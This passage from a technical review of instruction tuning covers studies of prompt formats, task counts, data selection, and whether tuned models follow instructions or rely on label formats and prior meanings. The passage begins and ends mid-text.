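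### Mixing both kinds of prompt

Not every training prompt needs both a task description and examples. For Flan 2022, Longpre and colleagues trained a T5 model with 3 billion weights on varying mixtures of zero-shot and few-shot prompts. Making as little as 5% of the prompts few-shot clearly improved zero-shot performance, and making at least 10% zero-shot improved few-shot performance. They had expected a trade-off between the two, particularly in a model this small. Mixtures with 10% to 90% few-shot prompts gave the best results.

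They also removed the few-shot templates from the full recipe to see what would be lost.

| Test | Full mixture, zero-shot | Full mixture, few-shot | No few-shot templates, zero-shot | No few-shot templates, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks included in tuning | 73.8 | 74.8 | 72.5 | 62.2 |
| MMLU | 50.3 | 52.4 | 47.3 | 38.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 26.2 | 39.3 | 27.6 | 30.8 |
| Tasks with written-out reasoning | 35.8 | 34.1 | 38.9 | 28.6 |

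Removing the templates lowered few-shot scores on all four tests, by almost 14 points on MMLU. Zero-shot scores fell by three points on MMLU but rose slightly on BIG-Bench Hard and the reasoning tasks, so the templates' benefit to zero-shot prompting depends on the test.

When trained without few-shot templates, the model scored lower on MMLU with demonstrations in the prompt (38.7) than without them (47.3). Demonstrations also lowered the MMLU scores of T5 models tuned on two older collections aimed at zero-shot prompts, from 41.4 to 34.8 after tuning on the original FLAN data and from 46.1 to 34.1 after tuning on P3.

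## How transfer depends on the number of tasks, the data per task and model size

The comparisons so far mostly changed the prompts and kept the training tasks fixed. Several teams also kept the format fixed and varied the number of tasks, the number of examples per task, or the model size.

### More tasks

Five of these experiments varied the number of tasks.

| Experiment | Weights in base model | Training tasks | Performance on held-out tasks |
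|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 137 billion | 1 to 7 clusters | rises without levelling off |
| MetaICL | 770 million | 7, 15, 30 or 61 datasets | rises on average, but depends on which datasets |
| T0 | 11 billion | 39, 49 or 55 datasets | median rises at each step |
| Tk-Instruct | 3 billion | up to 757 tasks | rises log-linearly |
| Flan 2022 | five sizes, up to 11 billion | 8 to 1,836 tasks | rises log-linearly, except in the smallest model |

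Wei and colleagues held out three task clusters (entailment, general-knowledge questions and commonsense reasoning) and tuned on the others, adding those with the most datasets first. Average performance on the held-out clusters rose with every addition except sentiment analysis. The later clusters were smaller, so the continued rise suggests that new types of task helped, not just more data. But they added the clusters in only one order, so the results don't show which clusters matter most. Sentiment data might have helped more if it had come first.

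They also kept the seven clusters fixed and varied the number of datasets in each. Using four datasets per cluster instead of one improved the held-out average by almost 10%.

"Log-linear" means that the score rises by a fixed amount each time the number of tasks is multiplied by a fixed factor. With n tasks,

score ≈ a + b · log₂ n

where b is the gain from each doubling. The scores Wang and colleagues report for their model with 3 billion weights give a rough value for b. It scored 48.4 after tuning on 128 tasks and 54.3 after tuning on all 757. That is 5.9 points for about two and a half doublings, or 2.3 points each. Another 2.3 points would therefore take another 757 tasks. The 11-billion-weight Tk-Instruct was 12.3 points behind a model trained directly on the test tasks. At the same rate, closing that gap would take about 30,000 tasks, far more than the 1,616 that 88 contributors wrote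 for the whole collection.

With growth of this kind, most of the benefit also comes early. If the gain in Flan 2022 between 8 and 1,836 tasks follows the formula exactly, half of it comes by about the 120th task.

When Longpre and colleagues varied the number of tasks in the Flan 2022 training data, they always included the same eight, so they could measure performance on familiar tasks as well as new ones. Scores on the familiar tasks peaked at around 200 training tasks and then fell, though larger models peaked later and declined less. Scores on MMLU, which was not in the training data, kept rising until all 1,836 tasks were included. A developer who cares about only eight tasks would therefore choose a smaller mixture than one who wants the model to handle unfamiliar requests.

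### The choice of tasks

Min and colleagues meta-trained on ten random sets each of 7, 15 and 30 datasets. Average performance rose with the number of datasets, but results differed noticeably between sets of the same size.

To see whether variety explained some of this, they compared two hand-picked sets of 13 datasets each. One covered question answering, entailment, relation extraction, sentiment, topic classification, hate-speech detection and other tasks. The other had only sentiment, topic and hate-speech datasets. They trained a model on each set and tested both on the same 26 target tasks.

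| Method | Untuned model | 13 similar datasets | 13 diverse datasets | All 61 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct MetaICL | 38.2 | 38.8 | 45.6 | 43.3 |
| Channel MetaICL | 42.9 | 45.3 | 47.2 | 49.1 |

(The "untuned" column is ordinary in-context learning with the same kind of scoring. The last column comes from the main experiment.)

For direct MetaICL, training on datasets similar to one another was hardly better than no training, and the 13 diverse datasets beat the full 61. The channel model gained much less from diversity and did best with all 61. Some of the gain from the diverse set may come from practice on closely related tasks rather than from variety, because the set included question answering and entailment, and the target tasks included entailment datasets such as RTE and CB.

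Flan 2022 gives another reason not to rely on task counts. Longpre and colleagues estimate that 1,556 of its tasks come from Super-NaturalInstructions, but removing that source from an equally weighted mixture lowered the MMLU score only from 47.3 to 46.8. Removing the part of P3 that didn't overlap with the original FLAN data lowered it to 44.7. They warn that performance may level off when too many tasks come from one source, and that adding tasks beyond 1,800 may not help unless the new ones are varied and of good quality.

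It is hard to change the number of instructions in real collections without changing much else. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, avoided this problem by using an artificial task in which the model replaces one string of letters with another. Each instruction is a rule such as "ca → p", which the model must apply to the first match in the input, so "zcaqca" becomes "zpqca". They trained small transformers from scratch on a million examples, divided among varying numbers of rules, and tested them on 100,000 examples with new rules.

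Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, despite having thousands of examples of each training rule, while models trained on at least 1,000 always did, even with so many rules that each appeared only a handful of times. The change came abruptly at around 400 rules. When some rules didn't match the input and the correct answer was to copy the input unchanged, models trained on few rules copied every input.

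The rules also had to be of different types. Zhang and colleagues trained models on rules for strings with a regular structure, such as repeated letters ("aaabbbccc"), repeated patterns ("abcabc") or mirrored patterns. A model trained on only one of these types scored zero on less regular strings, but models trained on all three could handle them if they were trained on more than 500 rules.

With 1,000 rules, accuracy dropped steeply once a few common rules took up most of the examples, but it hardly changed with 10,000 or more, presumably because the less common rules still supplied enough variety.

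These thresholds don't carry over to ordinary instruction tuning. The rules all describe the same operation with different letters, whereas summarising and translating are different operations. The small models also began with no knowledge of language, while MetaICL started from a pretrained model and improved with only 13 datasets. But Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect of variety in a pretrained model, Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. They gave it a harder task, replacing a word in a sentence and then encrypting the new word by shifting its letters. When its tuning data contained few different instructions, the model handled only the cases where no replacement was needed, but with more variety it began to solve the others too.

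### Examples per task

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of examples per task. Performance on held-out tasks stopped improving at about 64 examples per task, or about 48,000 across the 757 training tasks. Their tasks have 3,106 examples on average, but they warn that using many more than 64 takes longer and risks overfitting to the training tasks.

More labelled data usually helps in ordinary fine-tuning, because a model that will only ever classify entailment has to learn the difficult cases, and thousands of examples contain more of those than 64 do. Transfer depends less on the details of entailment than on learning how instructions relate to answers, and after a few dozen examples, another probably teaches the model little about that. The string-replacement results fit this explanation, because there too the variety of instructions mattered more than the number of examples of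 each. When Zhang and colleagues halved Llama 2's training data, cutting evenly across 9,000 instructions, its accuracy didn't fall.

A developer with a fixed labelling budget should therefore usually spend it on new tasks. But writing a new task costs more than labelling another example of an existing one, so the best balance also depends on those costs.

### Reversed tasks and balanced mixtures

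Reversing existing tasks creates new ones with little effort. Longpre and colleagues doubted that it would still help in a collection that already had more than a thousand tasks. They tuned T5 with 3 billion weights on the full Flan 2022 recipe and on versions that each lacked one component. BBH in the table stands for BIG-Bench Hard.

| Training recipe | Familiar tasks, zero-shot | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, few-shot | BBH, zero-shot | BBH, few-shot |
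|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Flan 2022 | 73.8 | 50.3 | 52.4 | 26.2 | 39.3 |
| Without reversed tasks | 73.8 | 41.7 | 41.2 | 18.4 | 24.2 |
| Without balanced sources | 71.2 | 45.4 | 45.8 | 15.1 | 24.3 |
| Without written-out reasoning | 73.3 | 47.5 | 46.9 | 18.2 | 30.0 |

Tests on the familiar tasks alone would have missed the benefit of the reversed tasks. Removing the reversed tasks made no difference to scores on the familiar tasks but lowered the zero-shot MMLU score by 8.6 points. That drop is almost as large as Flan 2022's lead over the original FLAN data, which gave the same base model a score of 41.4.

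Balancing the sources added 4.9 points on zero-shot MMLU. The exact weights may matter less than avoiding a badly uneven mixture. In the experiment that removed one source at a time, the weighted mixture scored 48.1 on MMLU, and equal shares scored 47.3.

### Does instruction tuning help small models?

Larger models generally do better after instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues found that Tk-Instruct's score rose log-linearly with both the number of weights and the number of tasks, so increasing one can partly substitute for increasing the other. T5-Large, with about 0.8 billion weights, scored 48.0 after training on 757 tasks, almost the same as the 3-billion-weight model trained on 128. Adding tasks takes effort once, whereas a larger model uses more computation every time someone uses it.

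Whether tuning improves a small model over its own untuned version is a separate question, and the early results conflicted.

| Experiment | Base model | Weights | Demonstrations in the input | Held-out performance after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | LaMDA-PT | 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion | no | worse |
| FLAN | LaMDA-PT | 68 billion, 137 billion | no | much better |
| T0 | T5 | 3 billion, 11 billion | no | better |
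| MetaICL | GPT-2 Large | 770 million | yes | better |
| MetaICL's multitask baseline | GPT-2 Large | 770 million | no | about the same |

Wei and colleagues suggested that a small model uses up its capacity on the roughly 40 training tasks and gets worse at everything else, while a large model has capacity left to learn how to follow instructions in general. Flan 2022 casts doubt on this as a general rule. T5-Base, with about 250 million weights, was still improving on MMLU at 1,836 tasks, and only the even smaller T5-Small peaked earlier. If 40 tasks could use up the capacity of a model with 8 billion weights, T5-Base should have reached its limit after only a few tasks. Limited capacity may explain why performance on familiar tasks declined beyond 200 training tasks, since larger models could train on more tasks before declining.

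The T0 researchers suggested that their more varied prompts might explain the difference. Variety may have helped, but small models can benefit from FLAN's data too. When Longpre and colleagues tuned the 3-billion-weight T5 on it, the model scored 41.4% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. They don't report its MMLU score before tuning, but even the 11-billion-weight T5 was close to chance on most of T0's tests, so tuning probably accounts for much of the gap between 41.4% and chance. Tuning on P3 gave a higher score, 46.1%, but P3 also contains different tasks, so its prompts may not be the reason.

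The T0 researchers' other explanation was the base model. T5, an encoder-decoder model, began its pretraining by filling gaps in text, which earlier studies had found more effective than the next-token prediction used for the decoder-only LaMDA-PT. Comparing the T5 model tuned on Flan 2022 with OPT-IML-Max, a decoder-only model from Meta with 175 billion weights, seems to support this. Longpre and colleagues estimate that about 94% of OPT-IML-Max's tuning tasks are also in Flan 2022, yet it scored 49.1 on zero-shot MMLU and 47.1 with demonstrations. The T5 model scored 50.3 and 52.4 with a fiftieth of the weights. But Longpre and colleagues suspect that the templates and the mix of prompt formats made the biggest difference, and the comparison can't separate their effects from that of the base model.

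MetaICL shows that a small decoder-only model can benefit from multitask training, at least with demonstrations in its input. Without them, the training barely helped GPT-2 Large and left it well behind the untuned model with channel scoring. Min and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's small size and partly to the strong channel baseline, which earlier studies had not used. The multitask model had no instructions, and when they added instructions on a smaller set of tasks, it beat the untuned zero-shot model by about three points. Chen and colleagues also improved GPT-2 Large with instructions alone, so small decoder-only models don't always need demonstrations, though the training and test tasks in that study were all yes/no classification.

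The choice of tests may explain some of the remaining disagreement. In Wei and colleagues' size experiment, one of the three held-out clusters consisted of COPA, HellaSwag, PIQA and StoryCloze. These are mostly continuation tasks, and even the largest FLAN clearly improved only on StoryCloze. A next-token model can often do such tasks before tuning, so tuning can make it worse, whereas T5 started near chance and could hardly get worse. Tuning FLAN's 8-billion-weight base model on P3's data would have been a more direct test, but none of these teams did so. The later results do show that instruction tuning does not always need a model with tens of billions of weights.

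### How little data is enough?

The best-known argument for tuning on very little data is the 2023 paper LIMA. Zhou and colleagues turned Meta's 65-billion-weight LLaMA into a capable assistant by tuning it on 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of prompts and answers. They argued that a model gains almost all of its knowledge in pretraining, and that tuning mainly teaches it what style to answer in.

This doesn't contradict the steady gains from adding tasks. LIMA was tested mainly on whether people liked its answers to open-ended requests, while Tk-Instruct and Flan 2022 were scored against reference answers on unfamiliar tasks. A thousand varied prompts may be enough to teach a large model to write a helpful reply but too few to cover unusual task formats. LIMA's data also had many different requests rather than many examples of a few, which the earlier experiments suggest is the better kind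 of small dataset.

Later work has tried to select good examples automatically. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, chose examples for tuning by how much they help as demonstrations. Their method uses perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. They measure the difficulty of an instruction x with answer y by

IFD(y | x) = PPL(y | x) / PPL(y)

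where PPL is the perplexity of the answer, with or without the instruction. A value near 1 means that the instruction hardly helps the model predict the answer. To rate a candidate example a, they place it before another instruction from the dataset, the probe b, and measure how much the difficulty falls:

influence of a on b = IFD(y_b | x_b) − IFD(y_b | a, x_b)

Suppose a probe's answer has a perplexity of 8 alone, 4 after its instruction, and 3.2 when the candidate is placed before the instruction (invented figures). The difficulty falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so the candidate's influence is 0.1. Each candidate has its own probes, which are related to it but differ from one another and are fairly complex. Its final rating is an average that gives more weight to less similar probes, so a candidate can't score well just by helping with near-copies of itself. Han and Huang then go through the candidates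 from highest to lowest rating, skipping any that are too similar to one they have already chosen.

They tuned two base models on the best 10% of two model-written datasets, Alpaca-GPT4 and WizardLM. GPT-4.1 mini compared these models' answers with those of models tuned on all the data. In the table, 1 means as many wins as losses, and 1.2 means that wins exceeded losses by 20% of the test items. The middle row shows Superfiltering, which selects examples by difficulty alone.

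| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca-GPT4 | Llama 3.1 8B, WizardLM | Mistral 7B, Alpaca-GPT4 | Mistral 7B, WizardLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10% selected by difficulty | 1.198 | 1.186 | 1.248 | 1.294 |
| 10% selected by influence | 1.215 | 1.169 | 1.261 | 1.308 |

With Llama and Alpaca-GPT4, the influence method's score rose steeply as the selection grew from 5% to 10% of the data, peaked at 15% and then fell slightly, so the extra examples seem to have been redundant or harmful. Selecting by difficulty worked nearly as well as selecting by influence, and better in one case, although the two methods chose largely different examples. The hardest tenth and the most influential tenth overlapped by 10% on Alpaca-GPT4 and 14% on WizardLM, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Over the full datasets, the difficulty and influence rankings were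 positively correlated, at 0.39 and 0.26, although the paper's abstract calls the relationship negative.

The main comparison does not include a random 10% sample. All five selection methods that Han and Huang tested outperformed training on the full data, so some of the improvement may come from using less data, however it is chosen. They also cite a 2025 warning by Moon, Seo and Lim that inconsistent training set-ups can distort studies of instruction data. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, selection raised Llama's score from 47.5 to 55.2 with Alpaca-GPT4 but lowered it from 55.4 to 52.8 with WizardLM, whose instructions are more complex.

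Their medical experiment did include a random sample, and selection clearly mattered there. Llama scored 46.0 on the MedQA exam questions after tuning on a selected 30% of the data, 29.5 after a random 30% and 44.2 after all of it. On the medical part of MMLU, however, it scored higher with the full data (71.3) than with the selected data (65.3). Across two models and three tests, the selected data gave higher scores than the full data in three of six comparisons. Han and Huang suggest that broad coverage may matter more for some specialised knowledge.

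They didn't test models above 8 billion weights or large mixtures such as Tulu 3. Their results show that a single dataset can be highly redundant, but a mixture of coding, tool use, science and conversation has much more to cover. Ettinger and colleagues still used about 2.1 million examples in the supervised stage of Olmo 3's instruct version.

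## What an instruction-tuned model learns from its instructions

LIMA claims that tuning mainly teaches a style of answering, which leaves two possible explanations for the gains described so far. A model that improves on held-out tasks may have learned to follow task descriptions. Or it may have learned only what answers look like, for example that a question about two sentences gets a "yes" or a "no", while its ability to compare the sentences came from pretraining.

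If tuning teaches a model to follow task descriptions, a description of the wrong task should make it do the wrong task, and training on descriptions with their content removed should help little. If tuning teaches output formats, misleading descriptions should do little harm as long as the permitted answers stay the same, and training on a bare list of labels should work nearly as well as training on a full definition. Both explanations can be partly right, and the balance may differ between models.

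### Prompts that describe the wrong task

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, wrote more than 30 entailment templates, many of them deliberately bad. Some asked about a different task, and others put an unrelated sentence where the question should be. One misleading template would turn the item about the late trains into this:

```
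All the trains were late this morning.
Is that grammatically correct?
One train arrived on time this morning.
```

When a template asks about grammar and the hypothesis is grammatical but not entailed, the answer is "yes" if the model judges grammar and "no" if it judges entailment. T0++, a version of T0 tuned on more datasets, scored 78% on RTE's entailment labels with this template, the same as with a question about entailment, "Are we justified in saying" followed by the hypothesis. A model that judged grammar would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%, because all the sentences in RTE are grammatical. T0++ still scored 72% when a remark about the inflections of Middle English replaced the question.

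More tuning made the wording matter more. The T0 with 3 billion weights did about equally well with proper and misleading templates. T0++ was the only model that scored significantly better with proper templates than with every kind of bad template. It has the same number of weights as the main T0, so the extra datasets used to tune it probably explain the difference.

Webson and Pavlick also trained several models on 4 to 256 labelled RTE examples, using one template at a time. Models learned as fast with irrelevant templates as with proper ones. The answer words mattered far more. For ALBERT, a small model, swapping "yes" and "no" lowered median accuracy by 22.2 points after 32 examples. With "cat" for entailment and "dog" for everything else, models often struggled to reach 60% after 64 examples, even with a proper template. This fits the idea that the skill comes from pretraining, during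 which models already learn the right associations for "yes" and "no".

Webson and Pavlick reject the idea that the models skip the template, because the models did much worse with nothing between the two sentences. But their argument also assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant prompts, and they had not tested any people.

Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) ran that test with crowdworkers in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* and found the assumption half wrong. Given two sentences, an irrelevant remark and a choice between "yes" and "no", most people judged entailment anyway. When the remark was about Middle English, people scored 79%, T0++ and Flan-T5 83%, and GPT-4 75%. Good scores with irrelevant prompts therefore don't show that a model reads differently from a person.

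Misleading prompts did affect people and models differently. The researchers picked items on which the task in the prompt and entailment had opposite answers, and people did the task they were asked to do. T0++ and Flan-T5 tended to judge entailment regardless. GPT-4 came closer to the human pattern, though its results varied widely between prompts. When asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, GPT-4 judged entailment every time, while people never did.

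### Training with the content removed

Tests on a finished model can't show what it needed from the instructions during training, only how it uses a prompt. For *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) therefore altered the training prompts in two ways. They tuned a T5 model with 770 million weights on Super-NaturalInstructions, using 10 to 800 examples per task.

In one experiment, researchers cut the definition of each classification task down to its labels. The entailment definition would become "Label: true. Label: false. Label: neither." For text-generation tasks, they removed the definition. Models trained and tested this way did almost as well as models given full definitions.

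The other experiment kept the definitions but replaced the solved example in each training prompt with one that had a wrong answer in the right format. With up to 50 training examples per task, the resulting models performed as well as models trained with correct solved examples, and with 200 they performed slightly worse. Tuning on altered prompts like these could still raise ROUGE-L from about 22 to 46.

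To see where the gain came from, Kung and Peng scored a baseline that picks at random from each classification task's permitted labels. Its accuracy was 42.6%, compared with 12.8% for untuned T5, largely because only 27% of T5's answers were permitted labels. After T5 was tuned on one example per task, 97% of its answers were permitted labels and its accuracy was 43%, about the same as guessing. With 200 examples per task its accuracy reached 52%, so it had learned more than which labels were permitted.

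The same check partly explains T0's poor result on Super-NaturalInstructions. About a third of T0's answers to the classification tasks were not permitted labels, and its accuracy was 34.0%, lower than guessing would give. When Kung and Peng restricted T0 to the permitted labels, its accuracy rose to 51.3%, so errors of format had hidden some of its skill. A Tk-Instruct model tuned on ten examples per task reached 47.1% under the same restriction.

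The prompts in the experiment with shortened definitions still contained two correct examples, so a model could work out the task from those. Kung and Peng's experiment with T0's training data avoids this problem because its prompts contain no examples. A 3-billion-weight T0 scored 60.7 overall when trained and tested with label lists alone, or with no prompt at all for writing tasks, compared with 61.9 with the original prompts. But T0's tests include entailment, which people also do by default when given two sentences and no instruction, so even a careful reader would lose little without the instruction on such tasks.

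FLAN's results seem to contradict all this, since tuning helped much less without instructions. Kung and Peng accept that definitions help but argue that they do so only by specifying which outputs are allowed. That is plausible for classification but less so for translation, which has no list of labels. FLAN beat the model tuned on dataset tags by almost nine points on translation, although the tags named the target language.

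The base model and the tuning data matter too. LLaMA, with 7 billion weights, lost about three points on both classification and writing tasks when Kung and Peng trained and tested it with shortened definitions. They also tested, without further training, Alpaca, a LLaMA model tuned on 52,000 varied instructions written by another model. Shortening the definitions lowered its classification accuracy from 45.1% to 41.7% and its score on writing tasks from 44.4 to 34.8. Alpaca evidently used the definitions on writing tasks. In its training data, the instruction was often the only sign of what to write, whereas a model tuned on a few hundred fixed tasks can often recognise the task from the input.

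Wrong examples at test time also lowered scores for all three kinds of model, whether they had trained on correct examples, wrong ones or none. The largest drops were mostly on analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?", where the answer is "bottle". At least for tasks of this kind, the models were clearly using the link between question and answer in the example.

### Random, reversed and meaningless labels

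In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) had found that models were much less sensitive to wrong answers in classification. They gave six language models, including GPT-3 and MetaICL, 16 demonstrations and replaced the correct labels with random ones from the task's own list, so Marta's bicycle sale might be marked "contradiction". Across 26 datasets, and with both direct and channel scoring, performance fell by 0 to 5 points for nearly all models.

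They then changed other parts of the demonstrations. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated text collection lowered most models' scores by 3 to 16 points. For direct models, replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points. Demonstrations that didn't pair inputs with labels helped little or not at all. The demonstrations mostly showed the models what the inputs, labels and layout looked like.

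MetaICL was the least sensitive to wrong labels, losing only 0.1 to 0.9 points. In classification, its direct version kept 95% of the benefit of demonstrations when these were random sentences paired with random labels from the label list. Min, Lyu and colleagues suggest that meta-training leads a model to rely more on whatever is easiest to use, and that a label list is easier to use than the relation between inputs and labels. This fits poorly with MetaICL's purpose, which is to teach models to learn a task from examples. This behaviour resembles the middle stage in Minegishi and colleagues' small transformer, when the model used the labels in its prompt but did not yet connect them with their items.

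Random labels are a weak test of whether correct labels matter, however, because about half of them are correct in a two-label task. When every label was wrong, GPT-J lost nearly ten points in classification, though it still did better than with no demonstrations. MetaICL kept 92% of its gain from demonstrations. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse when all the labels were reversed. The claim that correct labels hardly matter is therefore much better supported for MetaICL than for base models in general.

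Reversed labels also show whether a model relies more on its demonstrations or on what it already knows. If every demonstration calls good reviews "negative" and bad ones "positive", a model that learns from the prompt should do the same with the next review, and its accuracy against the true labels should fall below 50%. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested this with 16 demonstrations per label on Google's PaLM models and on Flan-PaLM, the same models after instruction tuning. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, so it often followed the reversed labels, but no Flan-PaLM model fell below 50%.

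Instruction tuning did help when the labels were the meaningless words "foo" and "bar". Flan-PaLM with 8 billion weights scored 9.6 points higher than PaLM of the same size and nearly matched PaLM with 62 billion. Jerry Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning strengthens both learning from demonstrations and reliance on what words already mean, but the second more. The improved learning therefore shows mainly with labels that have no prior meaning, because an existing meaning usually prevails over the demonstrations. This reliance on existing meanings is a reasonable result of training on data in which "positive" always means positive, and it may be useful when a few demonstrations are mislabeled.

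Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, tried to make the model rely more on demonstrations. They trained Flan-PaLM further on 22 classification datasets with the instructions removed and each label replaced by one of about 30,000 arbitrary numbers, words or letter strings. The table shows average accuracy on 11 new datasets before and after symbol tuning, with four demonstrations per label. Guessing would score 42.4%.

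| What the prompt contains besides demonstrations | 8 billion weights | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and meaningful labels | 63.9 → 57.6 | 74.3 → 75.5 | 82.2 → 84.4 |
| Meaningful labels only | 61.6 → 54.3 | 70.0 → 70.8 | 77.4 → 78.8 |
| Instruction only, arbitrary labels | 42.4 → 58.2 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 70.7 → 80.0 |
| Neither | 44.2 → 52.8 | 50.5 → 60.3 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

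Before symbol tuning, the smallest Flan-PaLM did no better than guessing when the prompt had a correct instruction but arbitrary labels. Although it had been instruction-tuned on about 1,800 tasks, it couldn't connect the instruction with unfamiliar answer words. The largest Flan-PaLM scored 70.7. Symbol tuning closed much of this gap, but it made the smallest model worse with ordinary labels, which Wei, Hou and colleagues think may be due to overfitting.

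Symbol tuning also raised performance on reversed labels by 26.5 to 34 points, although the training data contained no reversed labels. This brought average performance back to roughly chance, similar to or slightly above that of the untuned PaLM models. Symbol tuning made up for the loss caused by instruction tuning, but the models still did not follow reversed labels reliably.

### Following instructions without training on any

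If base models already have the skills, they may also know which answer belongs to which request. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, tested this by tuning two 7-billion-weight base models on LIMA's 1,030 answers with the instructions deleted, so the models could learn what a good answer looks like but not how answers relate to requests. In a second experiment, the researchers kept the instructions but used only one narrow kind of data, such as poems with their titles.

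A language model judged the results against those of the same base model tuned on all of LIMA, including the instructions. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

| Tuning data | Llama 2 7B, win rate | OLMo 7B, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA answers without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School maths problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
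| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Training on answers alone can work if the base model already ranks the right answer above other answers. Suppose that, after a request for a soup recipe, the recipe is 100 times as probable as an unrelated answer, but another request is 1,000 times as probable as the recipe (invented figures), so the base model will write another request. Tuning that makes every answer 10,000 times as probable relative to other text will make the recipe the most probable output without teaching the model anything about soup.

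Hewitt and colleagues checked the ranking directly. For two instruction–answer pairs (x, y) and (x′, y′), they counted how often

p_θ(y | x) > p_θ(y′ | x)

This held in 80.4% of cases for untuned Llama 2 and 77.4% after instruction tuning. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% before tuning and 74.3% after. By this measure, tuning did not improve the match between requests and answers.

The models tuned on one task, except the chess model, also answered ordinary requests normally. The model trained on poems wrote a paragraph of prose when asked how the US states got their names. The model trained on maths problems also explained the names, but it usually ended its answers to any request with four hash signs and a number, as the maths data do. The chess model kept producing chess games. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is because chess games nearly always begin with the same few moves.

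They even got a win rate of 24.4% from Llama 2 without further training. They multiplied its next-word probabilities by those of a small hand-written program with three rules. The rules made the answer more likely to end as it grew longer, discouraged repeated words, and changed the probabilities of 15 words throughout the answer. Removing any one rule lowered the win rate to between 10.4% and 16.3%.

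These results are strong evidence that a base model can match ordinary requests with suitable answers before any tuning, but weaker evidence that instructions are unnecessary. Including instructions still produced better answers, and most of the narrowly tuned models lost at least three in four comparisons against a model itself trained on only about a thousand examples. The comparisons also used open-ended requests, which usually make clear what kind of answer is wanted. A model needs the instruction more for an unusual classification task with its own labels, and on tasks closer to that kind, FLAN's average score stayed at its base model's level when it was trained without instructions.

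Some of the skill may also come from instruction data in the pretraining text. Hewitt and colleagues included OLMo because its developers had not intentionally added such data, and it behaved much like Llama 2. That rules out a hidden tuning stage, but OLMo may still have learned from the questions and answers that are common on the web. A model tuned only for recipes will probably answer other requests as a chatbot would, so developers need to give it the same safety tests as a chatbot.

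### What holds in newer models

Most of these experiments used models from 2022 or earlier, and small ones. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, repeated the idea of a conflicting instruction on five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 instruct models. They asked the models to pick a wrong option in a multiple-choice test, to report the opposite sentiment, or to give twice the answer to a sum. They measured failure only on the items that a model got right under the normal instruction:

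failure rate = P(the model still gives the normal answer | it was right under the normal instruction)

This separates a model that can't do the task from one that can but disregards the request.

| Test | Failure rate, 0.8 billion weights | Failure rate, 27 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| RACE, middle-school reading exams | 95.7% | 4.2% |
| ARC (challenge) | 79.8% | 0.5% |
| OpenBookQA | 70.6% | 1.4% |

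The smallest model behaved much as T0++ did with the question about grammar. When asked for a wrong option on the reading exams, it picked the right one nearly every time. The 27-billion-weight model almost always complied. The claim that instruct models largely ignore a prompt's instructions is therefore out of date for mid-sized models on simple instructions like these, but it remains true of very small ones. Compliance didn't always improve with size. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, the largest model solved 97% of the items but failed more often than the 9-billion-weight model to double its answer. Farajidizaji and Raina also cite a 2026 study by Fu and colleagues, who found that models with better mathematical reasoning don't necessarily comply better with a user's constraints. Qwen3.5's post-training is the same at every size, so the comparison shows the effect of size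 but can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

The idea that models disregard the labels in their demonstrations has held up less well. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses tasks that a model can't do from prior knowledge, such as working out which arithmetic operation a made-up operator stands for. Models performed at chance without demonstrations and well with them, and one corrupted demonstration could switch a model from the right rule to the wrong one. The models used the link between input and answer because the tasks required it. Sentiment labels are a special case, because a model can classify a film review well without learning anything from the prompt.

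Studies still disagree on whether small models can learn reversed labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that they cannot, and reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. But this rate counts predictions that match both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible in a two-label task when every label is reversed. The share of SST-2 predictions that matched the reversed labels is more informative. It was 52.6%, which is close to chance, so the demonstrations disrupted the models' usual answers but did not replace them with the new rule. By contrast, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all its models, including two with only about 1.3 billion weights, learned reversed labels on tasks about understanding a text, so size alone does not determine whether a model can learn them.

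Demonstrations can also override a clear instruction. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) cites work from the same year by Camassa and Shiller, in which repeated demonstrations that contradicted the instruction made models follow the demonstrated pattern instead. General benchmark scores did poorly at predicting which models would do this.

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, offer a theory of how the two kinds of evidence compete when a model never saw an instruction paired with the intended task in pretraining. One of their examples is "revert", which means "reply" in Indian English but usually "undo" in code. Suppose each demonstration makes the intended task three times as likely relative to a rival, and the unfamiliar wording makes the rival 27 times as likely (invented figures). After N demonstrations, the odds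 of the intended task are

3ᴺ / 27

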